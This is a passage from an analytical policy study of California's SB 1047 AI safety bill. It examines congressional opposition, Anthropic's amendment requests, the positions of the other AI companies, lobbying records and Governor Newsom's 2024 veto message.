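Some of California's most senior Democrats in Congress also relied on Fei-Fei Li's authority. Members of Congress rarely comment on state bills, but nine California Democrats publicly opposed SB 1047 in August 2024. Investors and open-source developers had already raised most of the members' objections. The members also argued that AI safety was a matter for the federal government, and this argument carried more weight because they would help write the federal rules.

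Zoe Lofgren of San Jose acted first. She was the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, which has jurisdiction over AI. In a letter to Wiener, Lofgren (2024) wrote that she rarely commented on state bills but had not expected this one to "move quickly", and she asked the legislature to put it aside for further study. Wiener (2024), in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, called the remark about speed "somewhat puzzling", since he had published an outline nearly a year earlier. He also wrote that he first learned of her concerns from the letter.

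| Date (2024) | Event |
|---|---|
| 7 August | Lofgren writes to Wiener |
| 11 August | Wiener replies |
| 13 August | Representative Ro Khanna issues a statement criticising the bill |
| 15 August | Eight House Democrats ask Newsom for a veto; an Assembly committee passes the bill with major amendments |
| 16 August | Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, issues a statement against the bill |
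| 19 August | Lofgren and Representative Anna Eshoo write to the Speaker of the Assembly about the amended bill |
| 28–29 August | Both houses pass the bill |
| 29 September | Newsom vetoes it and Lofgren commends him |

The eight members wrote their letter before the committee adopted the amendments, so they objected to the older text. Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill* lists the signatories as Lofgren, Eshoo, Khanna, Scott Peters, Tony Cárdenas, Ami Bera, Nanette Barragán and Lou Correa. Pelosi called the bill "well-intentioned but ill informed" in her statement, which Longterm Wiki's *Pelosi Statement in Opposition to California Senate Bill 1047* reproduces.

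Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) credited Wiener with "great improvements" in the amended bill and praised its new public reporting requirements, but they still saw substantial problems with its "underlying construct". Two days later Anthropic (2024), an AI company that had proposed many of the changes, told Newsom that the bill's benefits now probably outweighed its costs.

No Republican signed these letters. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who co-chaired the House's bipartisan AI task force, argued for federal rules in February 2025, after the veto. House Republicans then went further and tried to stop states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years.

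### Immature standards and hypothetical harms

Lofgren thought the science of AI safety was too young to support the law. She wrote that the bill required companies to follow guidance from industry and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency that develops technical standards, and that this guidance "does not yet exist".

She was partly right. In July 2024 NIST had published a document on the risks of generative AI and a detailed draft on how developers should manage the misuse of powerful models. Wiener cited both and conceded that the draft was not final. Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice, one of the bill's sponsors, denied in *Setting the Record Straight* that the bill required anyone to follow NIST's guidance. But when Wiener's office announced the bill, on the day NIST launched a consortium on AI safety, it promised that the bill would help write the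 consortium's best practices into law.

Lofgren argued more persuasively that developers had no standard test that could reliably show whether a model could cause a critical harm. Two competent laboratories testing whether a model helps people make a pathogen could easily reach opposite conclusions if one gave students an afternoon with the model and the other gave trained biologists a month. The developer would not know which conclusion a court would find more convincing.

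The final text's reasonable-care standard eased this problem. Wiener also pointed out that the largest developers had already promised the White House, and governments meeting in Seoul, that they would carry out safety tests, which makes it hard to claim that testing was impossible. But a company risks much less with a voluntary promise than with a legal duty, so the promises do not show that the tests were good enough to support penalties.

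Lofgren's other scientific objection was that the bill concentrated on "hypothetical existential risks" and largely ignored existing harms such as misinformation, discrimination and deepfakes. Wiener replied that OpenAI and Anthropic had themselves identified help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as a potential threat from their models. He also quoted Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who expected advanced models to be able to create novel pathogens soon. These were forecasts, however well informed, so Lofgren was right that the evidence was weaker for catastrophic risk than for deepfakes. Whether that was a reason to wait depended on how soon one expected the danger and how much time companies would need to prepare.

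The charge that California was neglecting present harms was much weaker. Its legislature usually handles such problems in separate bills. Wiener listed nine other bills, on subjects such as election deepfakes, sexual images and automated decisions, and said about 30 of the session's more than 50 AI bills were still moving forward. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) mentioned "several thoughtful proposals" on such risks the legislature had sent him. Wiener also told Lofgren that some of the companies fighting SB 1047 opposed some or all of the other bills he had listed. If so, a law aimed at present harms would have faced some of the same opponents.

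### Open models and companies leaving the state

Lofgren shared the open-source developers' fear that companies would stop releasing model weights if the law held them liable for other people's misuse. Mark Surman, the president of Mozilla, which develops the Firefox browser, told Roll Call he had a similar objection, although he said he wanted AI regulation.

Lofgren, like Li, was mostly mistaken about full shutdown. She wrote that developers would have to be able to turn off their systems at any time, and that no entrepreneur would build a product on a model whose developer "could pull the plug". Wiener replied, as Bengio soon did to Li, that the duty did not cover copies outside the developer's control. Many startups already build products on closed models hosted by other companies and accept the risk that those companies will withdraw the models. Lofgren and Eshoo did not repeat the complaint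 after the amendments.

Lofgren also cited a July report by the federal National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which advised the government to monitor the risks of open weights but not restrict them "at this time." The report was a good argument for leaving existing open models alone, but SB 1047 already did that.

In their August letter, Lofgren and Eshoo also argued that if California discouraged a company from publishing a dangerous model, someone in another state could publish it and Californians could download it. Any state law has this limitation, but it matters less when only a few companies can train such models and nearly all of them want customers in California, because Wiener intended the bill to cover any developer doing business there. Lofgren and Eshoo thought federal controls on the physical tools needed to make weapons would protect people better, but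 such controls would do little about cyberattacks, which the bill also covered.

The two members were also unconvinced by Wiener's assurance that only a few large companies would have to comply. They worried that those companies would influence the regulators and protect their own dominance. Wiener had added the $100 million threshold largely to reassure startups, but it led to this new objection. Lofgren and Eshoo suggested finding ways for small companies to comply safely with the same requirements as large ones, but startup investors would probably have liked that even less.

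The evidence that companies would leave California was weak. Lofgren's example was Meta's decision not to release an advanced model in Europe, which she attributed to the European Union's precautionary rules. A company can withhold a product from a market without moving its offices, so the example is better evidence for her fear that Californians would lose access to some models than for her fear that companies would incorporate elsewhere. Wiener replied that businesses had made similar threats over California's data privacy law and that the state remained the centre of the industry. That is a fair answer to predictions of collapse, although nobody can observe how many companies would have started in California without the privacy law.

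### Should California have deferred to Congress?

In her first letter, Lofgren mentioned her committee's jurisdiction mainly to explain why she was writing, and did not argue that California should leave the subject to Congress. The eight members appear to have introduced that argument on 15 August, and Pelosi pointed to the House task force the next day. Bloomberg Government's *Vetoed California AI Bill Renews Pressure for Congress to Act* (2024) quoted a letter sent to members after the veto, which described them as having cited "ongoing work in Congress and in federal agencies as an alternative". The argument was therefore more than a fallback that the members adopted once Wiener had softened the bill.

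Lofgren and Eshoo made the fullest case for federal rules on 19 August. They recalled defending California's privacy laws, and its right to set its own standards under the Clean Air Act, against preemption, in which federal law displaces state law. They thought AI safety was different because the federal interest was "substantial". They argued that the United States could lose its lead over China, and that AI crossed national borders, so the federal government would have to negotiate any international agreement.

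These are good reasons to want a federal law, but weaker reasons for a state to do nothing while there is none, because a California testing requirement would not have stopped the president from negotiating with other countries. The members also did not explain why privacy, which involves many of the same global companies, was a proper subject for state law when AI safety was not.

Wiener's main reply was that, apart from banning TikTok, Congress had passed no major technology legislation "since computers used floppy disks". This was an exaggeration, since Lofgren and Eshoo had helped write the National AI Initiative Act of 2020. But the results they listed from their work were research programmes, a NIST framework for managing AI risk, fifteen committee hearings since 2019 and numerous task force meetings. President Biden had also issued an executive order on AI in 2023. Nothing on their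 list required a company to test a model before release or allowed anyone to sue if it did not.

Wiener offered two California precedents. The first was a data privacy law the state passed in 2018; six years later, Congress still had no equivalent. The second was net neutrality, the principle that internet providers must treat all traffic equally. According to Fast Company, Wiener co-wrote the 2018 state law that restored net neutrality protections after the Trump administration had overturned the federal ones.

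The precedents show that California could regulate technology without waiting for Washington, but they are less useful for judging SB 1047's contents. The net neutrality law restored protections that internet providers had already lived under, whereas no company had experience of SB 1047's duties. In Route Fifty's *Lawmaker warns of ‘patchwork’ state AI laws* (2025), Obernolte cited privacy as an example of what happens when Congress fails to act and each state writes its own rules. Wiener also blamed Congress, but he thought a state should fill the gap, while Obernolte wanted Congress to hurry.

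Gandhi pointed out that Congress could override any state law it disliked by passing a federal one, so the members could still have replaced SB 1047 if Newsom had signed it. This answer is strong, but it leaves out that companies would have had to comply in the meantime. It also leaves out that the law might have gained defenders who would resist a weaker federal replacement, as Lofgren and Eshoo had resisted one for California's privacy laws.

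### Was Congress a real alternative?

Jacobs and Weaver's third mechanism depends on a workable alternative, but the members of Congress offered Newsom only another body that could decide the question, with no alternative text to compare with SB 1047. This could still help a Democratic governor politically, because he could refuse to sign a bill that his own party's legislators had passed by wide margins and say that he wanted rules from a body better placed to write them.

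Even in 2024, the federal government was a weak alternative source of binding AI rules. Congress was studying AI but had failed for years to agree on privacy legislation. In *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto* (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024), Lofgren said that Congress and the administration were "both moving on AI governance", but the Biden administration left office less than four months later.

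Later events confirmed the doubts. The task force that Pelosi had cited produced a roadmap for legislation, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Leader Obernolte to Steer Policy Push in Incoming Congress* (2025). In 2025, NOTUS's *House Republicans Want to Block States From Regulating AI* reported that Congress had made no progress on guardrails, though Obernolte hoped for a law in "months, not years". The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* shows that a federal framework was still being drafted in 2026. The members could not have known all of this when they wrote in August 2024, but they knew that no bill comparable to SB 1047 was close to passing Congress.

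A smaller federal law might have been easier to pass. Lofgren and Eshoo had said they supported SB 1047's whistleblower protections and its plans for CalCompute. MacKenzie reported in *ARI Urges California Members to Lead on AI Following SB 1047 Veto* that Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, wrote to the members who had asked for a veto and urged them to lead on the provisions they had supported. The request was a reasonable test of whether they wanted federal rules or mainly wanted the state bill to fail, although members of the House minority could not pass a law alone.

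### What moved the members

Lofgren held a committee post, and Eshoo sat on the AI task force and the Energy and Commerce Committee. Both had spent years on AI policy, which probably made them trust their own judgement more than Sacramento's. They may also have preferred a federal solution because their committees would help to write it, though that wouldn't make their arguments wrong.

Several members represented places where the technology industry is a major employer, including San Jose, Santa Clara, Palo Alto and San Francisco. Their districts' economic interests could explain why these members worried about companies leaving. That explanation is weaker for Peters, who represented San Diego. Public opinion is an unlikely explanation, because 77 percent of likely California voters supported the bill in a poll Gandhi cited. Poll results on complicated bills depend heavily on how the pollster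 describes the bill, but nothing suggests that voters were demanding a veto.

Lofgren and Eshoo wrote that their staff constantly discussed AI risks with academics, civil society groups, companies of all sizes, open-source developers, venture capital firms and federal agencies. They attached a staff memo on the amendments. GovTech's *Congressional Democrats Urge Veto of California AI Bill*, a reprinted San Francisco Chronicle report, noted that their arguments appeared to echo those of Meta and of venture capitalists such as Marc Andreessen. Gandhi made the same accusation but allowed that the echo might be unintentional. The resemblance does not show that lobbyists wrote the letters, because people who read the same essays and talk to the same experts often repeat the same points.

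KQED, the San Francisco public broadcaster, went further, reporting that AI proponents had "rallied" Lofgren, Khanna and Pelosi to help kill the bill, but it did not describe any particular meeting or request. The members' influence on industry lobbying is easier to document. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce cited Lofgren and Khanna in its letter to Newsom, and on 27 August the R Street Institute and seven other organisations quoted the eight members in theirs. Industry groups could now present their case as one that senior Democrats shared.

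Representatives from Silicon Valley often raise money from people in the technology industry, but neither Wiener nor Gandhi alleged in his reply that donations had influenced the members. Campaign records could identify the members with industry donors, but unless a member's position had shifted after a donation, they could not show whether the money changed the member's view or went to someone who already held it.

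Politico reported that Pelosi might be opposing Wiener because he was likely to run for her seat, possibly against her daughter Christine. She rejected this in KQED's *Pelosi Blasts California AI Bill Heading to Newsom’s Desk as ‘Ill-Informed’*, saying that her position had "nothing to do with elections". London Breed, then San Francisco's mayor and a longtime ally of Wiener, also wanted more work on the bill, so a local Democrat could object to it without a family rivalry. Wiener did launch a campaign for Pelosi's seat in October 2025, according to Broadband Breakfast's *California State Senator Eyes Pelosi’s House Seat* (2025), but that is not evidence of her motives in 2024.

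## The AI companies and the August 2024 amendments

On 15 August 2024, the day eight members of Congress asked Newsom to veto SB 1047, the Assembly Appropriations Committee passed a heavily amended version. The amendments are the closest thing to an experiment in the bill's history, because its design changed while its author and aim stayed the same. The experiment is imperfect because Wiener changed many provisions at once and kept several that opponents had attacked. A group that stayed opposed may have had a fixed position, or it may have had a complaint he had not addressed.

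### Anthropic's list

Google, Meta and Microsoft had sent lawmakers long letters before the amendments. According to LAist's *Why Silicon Valley wants to kill this AI bill* (2024), Google predicted that California would become "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions" for AI. Rob Sherman, Meta's deputy chief privacy officer, argued that the bill would discourage companies from releasing open models such as Meta's Llama.

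In a letter of 23 July to Buffy Wicks, who chaired the Appropriations Committee, Anthropic (2024) said it opposed the current text but would support the bill if the legislature made every change it proposed, and "may or may not" support it if the legislature made only some of them. Anthropic wanted to keep what it called the bill's "safety core", under which the largest developers would publish a safety plan, be honest about it and have an incentive to make it work. It blamed much of the opposition on provisions outside that core. If Anthropic was right, removing those provisions should have reduced the opposition.

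| Anthropic's request in July | Final text |
|---|---|
| Before any harm, enforce only against missing or ignored safety plans, false statements about them and imminent catastrophic risks | Fines on developers mostly limited to harm or imminent threats; court orders possible for any violation |
| Count the quality of a developer's plan when judging whether it took reasonable care | Accepted |
| Abolish the Frontier Model Division and let an existing agency raise the thresholds | Division abolished; the agency could also lower the computation thresholds |
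| Remove perjury | Accepted |
| Drop the rule that developers and cloud companies publish uniform prices | Accepted |
| Treat fine-tuning as a new model above $10 million or 10 percent of the original cost, whichever is greater | $10 million condition added, without the percentage |
| Stop naming deletion of a model as a remedy, and require secure storage instead | Deletion no longer named; no storage rule |
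| Limit whistleblower protection to direct employees and to breaches of the safety plan | Contractors' own duties eased; protection stayed broad |
| Drop identity checks on large cloud customers | Refused |
| Allow 15 days to report a safety incident | Refused; 72 hours kept |
| Remove the catch-all category of "other grave harms" | Refused |

The Los Angeles Times (2024) reported that Wiener thought the amendments took Anthropic's concerns into account. On 21 August Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Newsom that the new bill was about halfway between the company's version and the original. He wrote that "its benefits likely outweigh its costs", but added that "we are not certain of this". He thought companies like his could manage the burden. He favoured the bill mainly because nothing then stopped a developer from making misleading statements about its safety plan or test results.

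This was less than the support Anthropic had promised for a full set of changes, although CalMatters (2024) counted the company among the bill's supporters. A year later, when it endorsed another of Wiener's bills, Anthropic wrote that "prescriptive technical mandates" had plagued the 2024 effort. Anthropic was also unusually well placed to accept SB 1047. It already had a safety plan of the kind the bill required and had applied it to two product launches, so a legal duty to have one would have burdened it less than it would have burdened a competitor without one.

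### Fines before harm

Anthropic pressed hardest for a limit on the Attorney General's power to punish a company before anyone had been hurt. It argued that nobody yet knew which safety practices worked, and that setting requirements too early might force every company to follow poor ones. Its leaders had spent months drafting its own safety plan, and the first product launch still exposed many ambiguities in it. Anthropic preferred deterrence, in which companies choose their own precautions and pay if a defect in those precautions leads to a catastrophe.

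According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, the June version of the bill let the Attorney General seek a fine for any violation, up to 10 percent of the cost of developing the model (excluding labour) for a first violation. It allowed court orders, damages and forced shutdowns only after harm or when there was an imminent threat. The final text nearly reversed this. The Attorney General could seek a fine for breaking the main safety duties only if the violation caused harm or created an imminent threat, but could ask for a court order over any violation.

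Suppose a developer spends $100 million on a model and skips $1 million of testing that its own safety plan requires, but nothing goes wrong. Under the June version, the Attorney General could have sought up to $10 million. If the developer thought it had a one in five chance of paying that, the expected fine would have been $2 million, twice what it saved by skipping the tests. Under the final version, the expected fine is zero. The Attorney General can ask a court to order the tests, but the developer would then pay only the $1 million it should have spent anyway, plus legal costs.

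The amendments left in place the threat of having to pay after a disaster. A developer that had ignored its own plan would have had a weak position in court and could have owed damages as well as a fine. This threat works best on a company that believes a disaster is possible and has enough money to pay for one. Anthropic presented its approach as appealing to sceptics of catastrophic risk, who could choose not to guard against dangers they did not believe in, "though they do so at their own peril". But sceptics are the developers a safety law most needs to influence, and the peril would fall on other people too. If a company with $1 billion in assets caused $20 billion of damage, the victims would bear most of the loss.

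Annual audits and court orders made up for some of the lost deterrence. The published audit report could have revealed skipped tests without a lawsuit. People disagreed about how far court orders reached. Calvin, in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, wrote that California courts grant them only when a wrongful act threatens irreparable injury. Amodei thought the Attorney General kept broad authority to use them to enforce the whole bill before any harm, and called it "a vector for overreach". Consumer Watchdog, an advocacy group, understated this power when it told its readers that the Attorney General could now seek an order only after an event. The text set no such condition.

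Wiener may have conceded more than Anthropic asked for on one point. The company wanted the state to be able to act against a developer that failed to publish or follow a safety plan, even if no harm resulted. It did not specify the penalty, but the final text allowed little more than a court order for that failure. The change therefore weakened the part of the bill that almost every company claimed to follow voluntarily.

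### The companies that did not move

OpenAI seems to have declared its opposition only after the amendments, in a letter to Wiener with the same date as Amodei's. OpenAI (2024) said it supported the aim of developing frontier models safely, but that the federal government should regulate them because of their importance for national security and competition with China. It said states could deal with matters such as deepfakes and bias in hiring. Wiener replied that the company "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). He was nearly right, since OpenAI mentioned the Board of Frontier Models and the Attorney General's role mainly to argue that federal agencies had more expertise.

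Amodei agreed that the federal government might in theory be the better regulator, but he doubted that Congress would act within the one to three years in which he thought serious misuse might become possible. Two companies that would both have had to comply with the bill therefore reached different conclusions about the same text in the same week, largely because they disagreed about whether it was safe to wait for Congress, a disagreement that no amendment to a state bill could have settled.

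In *SB 1047 Final Takes and Also AB 3211*, a supporter of the bill proposed asking OpenAI whether it would back an identical federal law. This would have been a useful question because, as the letter describes them, none of the three federal bills that OpenAI said it had endorsed would have required a company to test its models. Those bills would have backed the new US AI Safety Institute, widened access to research computing and paid for AI education.

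Google and Meta still opposed the bill at the Assembly vote, according to CalMatters. Meta had a specific reason to do so, since the final text still made developers responsible for modified versions of their models, which made publishing weights risky. Microsoft's position after the amendments is unclear. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, said California should pass the bill, according to the Reuters explainer *Big Tech wants AI to be regulated*. He described himself as a long-standing advocate of AI regulation, so the amendments may have had little to do with his support. xAI itself does not appear to have taken a position.

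### Employees who supported the bill

On 9 September, at least 113 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI wrote to Newsom in support of the bill. They were a small fraction of the companies' workforces, and some had already left. Still, several were publicly contradicting their employer, which is harder than signing a letter one's colleagues agree with.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who had resigned from OpenAI earlier that year, told CalMatters why he supported SB 1047. He alleged that in 2022 Microsoft had given a few thousand users in India early access to an OpenAI model without the approval OpenAI's safety rules required. He believed the bill would have prevented this or led an employee to report it promptly. In June he and more than a dozen other current and former employees had signed a letter calling for better protection for AI whistleblowers, and the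 Assembly privacy committee opened its analysis of the bill with a passage from it. On the committee's recommendation, the legislature then extended the bill's whistleblower protection to warnings about dangers that broke no law.

Google, Meta and Microsoft said little about the bill's whistleblower protections in their letters. They may have found it awkward to object publicly while former OpenAI staff were describing the agreements that had kept them quiet. The protections were one of the few parts of the bill that gave an identifiable group something it had asked for, and people from that group defended the bill. Most of them probably also worried about the technology, so the protections may not have been their main reason for defending it.

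### Why concessions moved so few opponents

| Group | Main objection | Amendment that addressed it | Position afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-source developers | Responsibility for modified models | Narrower shutdown duty; $10 million condition for fine-tuning | AI Alliance still objected |
| Startup investors | New liability and shifting thresholds | No perjury clause or Division; reasonable care | Andreessen Horowitz partners asked for a veto |
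| Founders who signed Y Combinator's letter | Prison for failing to foresee misuse | Perjury clause removed | Unknown |
| Academic opponents | Fewer open models for research | Narrower shutdown duty | Berkeley organisers asked for a veto |
| Members of Congress | Immature standards; a federal matter | Reasonable care; nothing on federal rules | Lofgren and Eshoo praised the changes but still objected |
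| Business associations | Liability for other people's misuse | Fines mostly limited to harm or imminent threats | Opposed |
| OpenAI | A federal matter | None | Opposed |
| Google | Damage to California's AI industry | No single amendment | Opposed |
| Meta | Liability for open models | Same as for open-source developers | Opposed |
| Microsoft | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Anthropic | Fines before harm | Fines mostly limited to harm or imminent threats | Benefits "likely" outweighed costs |

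Only Anthropic clearly changed its position. Its claim that inessential provisions had caused much of the opposition did not hold up well, but Wiener kept enough of those provisions that the amendments did not fully test it.

Several opponents rejected the bill's basic approach, so better wording would hardly have satisfied them. After the amendments, a coalition of business groups sent Assembly members the California Chamber of Commerce's *Floor Alert* (2024), which said that "no amount of fine-tuning or clarification" could repair the bill and called for a national approach. It acknowledged the changes on perjury and the timing of tests but repeated the claim that developers would be "automatically liable" for harm from products built on their models, although the final text required proof that the developer had broken one of the bill's duties. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce told Newsom on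 22 August that the requirements were premature and would duplicate federal work.

The amendments also came late. According to FastDemocracy, the legislature printed amended texts on 19 and 22 August, leaving the Assembly six days with the final wording before it voted. Amodei thought the bill had attracted so much opposition partly because its supporters had underrated the importance of avoiding unnecessary burdens "until very late in the process". But the timing explains less of the opposition in September, when the AI Alliance and the Berkeley professors still objected even though opponents had had several weeks to read the new text.

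By then most opponents had also publicly committed to opposing the bill. A trade association that tells its members a bill will ruin the industry cannot easily tell them two weeks later that it is acceptable. Anthropic had avoided this problem by publishing its conditions in advance, so it could change its position without admitting a mistake. That is probably part of why it moved, though a company that publishes its conditions is also likely to want a deal.

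Because trust was low, concessions that depended on how officials would behave were worth less. Even Amodei, who by then leaned towards the bill, said the remaining burdens would be manageable only if the executive branch was judicious, and he warned it not to "commandeer" the bill for unrelated goals. Investors who had accused Wiener that summer of misunderstanding their industry, and whom he had accused of spreading falsehoods, had less reason to trust a state agency's judgment.

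### Were the amendments meant for legislators?

For the bill to become law, Wiener needed 41 votes in the 80-seat Assembly, 21 in the 40-seat Senate, and a governor willing to sign. He did not need the support of OpenAI or the Chamber of Commerce. The Appropriations Committee passed the amended bill 11–3, and it then passed the Assembly with seven votes more than it needed and the Senate with nine more. Amodei's letter probably helped. Opponents had been telling legislators that the bill would cripple AI companies, and Amodei wrote that Anthropic, which expected to have to comply, could do so.

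On this reading, the amendments worked even though the opponents did not change their position. The evidence is thin, because no chamber voted on the July text and members may have supported the bill for reasons unrelated to the changes. The August margins were also narrower than the Senate's in May. But losing eight votes would have defeated the bill in the Assembly, and Wiener does not seem to have lost existing allies through the concessions. The three sponsoring groups continued to support the bill, and the employees wrote their letter after he had removed from the bill most of the power to fine companies before harm occurred.

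## Governor Newsom's veto and its possible causes

SB 1047 passed every recorded vote in the legislature, so by September 2024 Newsom was the only person who could still stop it. He explained his veto in a short message to the Senate.

### The veto message

Newsom (2024) accepted much of the case for regulation. He agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and he wrote that "safety protocols must be adopted". He objected to how the bill chose which models to regulate, and to what he saw as a lack of evidence behind it.

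Newsom doubted that a law should select models by the money and computation spent on training them, and suggested that it might evaluate a system's actual risks instead. But SB 1047's first duties began before training, when there was no model to test. The threshold was a rough way of deciding which companies had to do the testing. It would have covered some harmless models and missed some dangerous ones, but he did not propose another way to decide.

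Newsom also warned that the bill could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might prove as dangerous as the largest ones. For example, a model trained only on biological data, with 10^24 operations at a cost of $1 million, would have fallen a hundredfold short of both the computation and the cost thresholds, even if it could design a pathogen better than any general chatbot. Newsom was right about this gap, but it is a weak reason for a veto, because without the bill neither small nor large companies had its safety duties. The bill would have made things worse only if people had become less careful because of it, and he offered no evidence that they would.

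Wiener had widened this gap by adding the cost condition to reassure startups, and this concession to one group of critics left the bill more open to the governor's objection. The February text probably would not have covered the biology model either, because it used general benchmarks to compare models.

Newsom next complained that the bill did not take into account whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, for critical decisions or with sensitive data. He wrote that it applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" if a large system performed them. This description is partly misleading. If a shop had used a covered model to write product descriptions, the bill would have imposed duties on the model's developer but not on the shop. Those duties would have applied to the model as a whole, however customers used it.

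Rules on how AI is used make sense for discrimination in hiring or lending, and Colorado's 2024 act took that approach. They are poorly suited to the dangers SB 1047 targeted, because someone who uses a model to build a weapon will not follow rules for users. Astral Codex Ten, a blog whose author supported the bill, made this point using al-Qaeda as an example.

Finally, Newsom wanted rules based on an "empirical trajectory analysis", presumably a study of how AI systems' abilities and risks have developed. He pointed to guidance the US AI Safety Institute was writing and to risk studies by his own agencies. This is his strongest objection, because the tests for catastrophic risk were immature. But he did not say how much evidence would be enough, and he had just agreed that the state could not wait for a catastrophe to provide that evidence.

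### How the message differed from the opponents' case

| Subject | What opponents had argued | What Newsom wrote |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | The bill might reach startups | The bill missed small models that might be dangerous |
| Open-weight models | Companies would stop publishing them | Nothing |
| Shutdown and liability | Both would frighten developers | Nothing |
| Who should regulate | Congress, according to OpenAI and several members | California may need to act alone |
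| What to regulate | Misuse of models, not their development | Systems according to where people deploy them |
| Evidence | Testing standards were immature | Rules needed an empirical basis |
| Economy | Companies and investment would leave | California had 32 of the 50 leading AI companies |

The two cases overlap in the last three rows. They nearly contradict each other on the models covered, and Newsom flatly rejected the argument for leaving the subject to Congress.

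The bill's opponents still claimed the veto as a victory. Roll Call (2024) reported that Marc Andreessen thanked Newsom for "siding with California Dynamism, economic growth, and freedom to compute". Ng's newsletter celebrated a win for open source, though the governor had not mentioned open source. Astral Codex Ten doubted that anyone really believed the bill should fail because it left out small models.

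Newsom would probably have repeated more of the coalition's arguments if they had persuaded him, but he had reasons to omit some. The amendments had weakened the complaints about prison and shutdown, and he could hardly argue that only Congress should write AI laws if he meant to sign one later. The veto message is therefore weak evidence that the coalition changed his mind about the bill's contents. It also reveals little about whether he gave way to pressure, because politicians rarely admit this there.

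### What the lobbying records show

California makes organisations report what they spend on lobbying each quarter, but not how much they spend on each bill. Google reported more than $10.7 million for July to September 2024, the largest quarterly total by any organisation in a decade, according to CalMatters. This total is weak evidence about SB 1047, because about $9.75 million went to two associations that campaigned against bills to make technology companies pay for journalism. That left roughly $1 million for everything else, and Google had lobbied on more than 30 bills.

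Wiener played down Google's efforts in the Capitol, saying in LAist's *Why no one spent more than Google to lobby California officials* (2024) that "it was not a tidal wave of activity" and that the company had mostly worked against his bill online. Facebook and Google together spent nearly $800,000 on SB 1047 and dozens of other policies in the first half of the year, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Careful not to stifle innovation, Newsom hesitates on major tech bills* (2024). These figures do not support the idea that the industry simply outspent the bill's supporters.

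The records are less useful for showing who had access to the governor. According to The American Prospect, Andreessen Horowitz hired Jason Kinney, whose birthday dinner Newsom had attended in breach of the state's pandemic rules, to lobby him for a veto. Y Combinator, which had never formally lobbied in California before, also hired a lobbyist with close ties to Newsom. Ron Conway, a San Francisco investor who opposed the bill, was among more than half a dozen technology executives and investors who had each given over $100,000 to Newsom's campaign against his recall in 2021. Those donations came well before SB 1047, so they cannot have been payments for the veto, but they do suggest that Newsom would take Conway's calls.

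### Why Newsom might have vetoed it

Newsom seems to have been undecided, or wanted people to think so. In mid-September he stood backstage at a Salesforce conference while two leaders in AI argued for and against the bill. He told the Los Angeles Times that with this kind of bill, the decision "depends on who the last person on the call was". If he was even half serious, the lobbyists' access mattered a good deal. But supporters had access too. More than 125 actors and other entertainers, including prominent Democrats, asked him to sign, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024).

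The industry's importance to the state's economy is the best-documented explanation, because Newsom kept mentioning it. Politico's *Gavin Newsom and Silicon Valley quash AI safety effort* (2024) quoted him as saying, weeks before the veto, "We dominate this space, and I don't want to lose that competitiveness." California relies heavily on income tax from wealthy residents, and the technology industry's good and bad years had helped swing the state budget from a large surplus to a deficit. Kim-Mai Cutler, an investor active in San Francisco politics, thought Newsom was unlikely to sign a bill that faced so much organised local opposition, especially from an industry with such an effect on the budget.

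His caution also came before most of the campaign. KQED reported that September that Newsom, asked directly about the bill in May, had said lawmakers should respond to calls for regulation without overdoing it. The founders' letter came in June and the congressional letters in August. Trade groups had opposed the bill since the spring, so he may already have heard from some of them, but the investors can hardly have caused a doubt he expressed before they had properly organised.

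Despite his economic worries, Newsom signed a law in the same session limiting "addictive feeds" for children, over the objections of the industry groups Chamber of Progress and NetChoice. He also signed 17 bills on particular uses of generative AI, but for the second year running he vetoed a bill requiring human operators in heavy driverless trucks. He may have been more willing to regulate how companies used a technology than how they built it, because he feared losing the companies that built it.

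Some commentators have suggested that national ambition may have influenced Newsom's veto. Catie Stewart, a consultant who used to work for Wiener, told Politico that upsetting technology donors was "a scary thing" for anyone considering a presidential run in the next four to eight years. KQED's *California Blinks* (2024) raised the same possibility, although it assumed that Newsom's ambitions were on hold while Kamala Harris was running for president. Nobody has published evidence that a donor threatened him or that he discussed the bill in those terms. Ambition could also have been a reason to sign, since a national poll paid for by one of the bill's sponsors found that 80 percent of registered voters wanted him to do so. It would explain the veto only if he expected donors to remember the bill longer than voters would.

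Fei-Fei Li's influence on Newsom is easier to see after the veto than before it. She had interviewed him on stage earlier in the year, and on the day of the veto he announced that she would help lead a group of experts on AI guardrails. This shows that he trusted her, but not that she advised him to veto the bill. Her main arguments in August were about open models and the shutdown duty, and neither appears in his veto message. He also had letters from Bengio and Hinton, who were at least as eminent and wanted him to sign. Expert advice could therefore have decided the matter only if he had some other reason to prefer one group of experts.

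Teri Olle of Economic Security California, one of the sponsors, called it "ironic" to put outspoken critics of the bill in charge of designing safeguards. Li replied that it would be ironic to design them without the people building AI.

Newsom may also have disliked the bill's design. The AI bills he signed that month mostly dealt with particular uses, such as election deepfakes, which is consistent with his veto message. Scott Kohler and Ian Klaus, in a Carnegie Endowment commentary, thought early provisions such as the perjury penalties had helped make SB 1047 a target for criticism (Kohler and Klaus (2024), in *A Heated California Debate Offers Lessons for AI Safety Governance*). Newsom objected to none of those provisions, most of which had been removed before the veto. If they contributed to the veto, they did so by increasing the opposition he faced.

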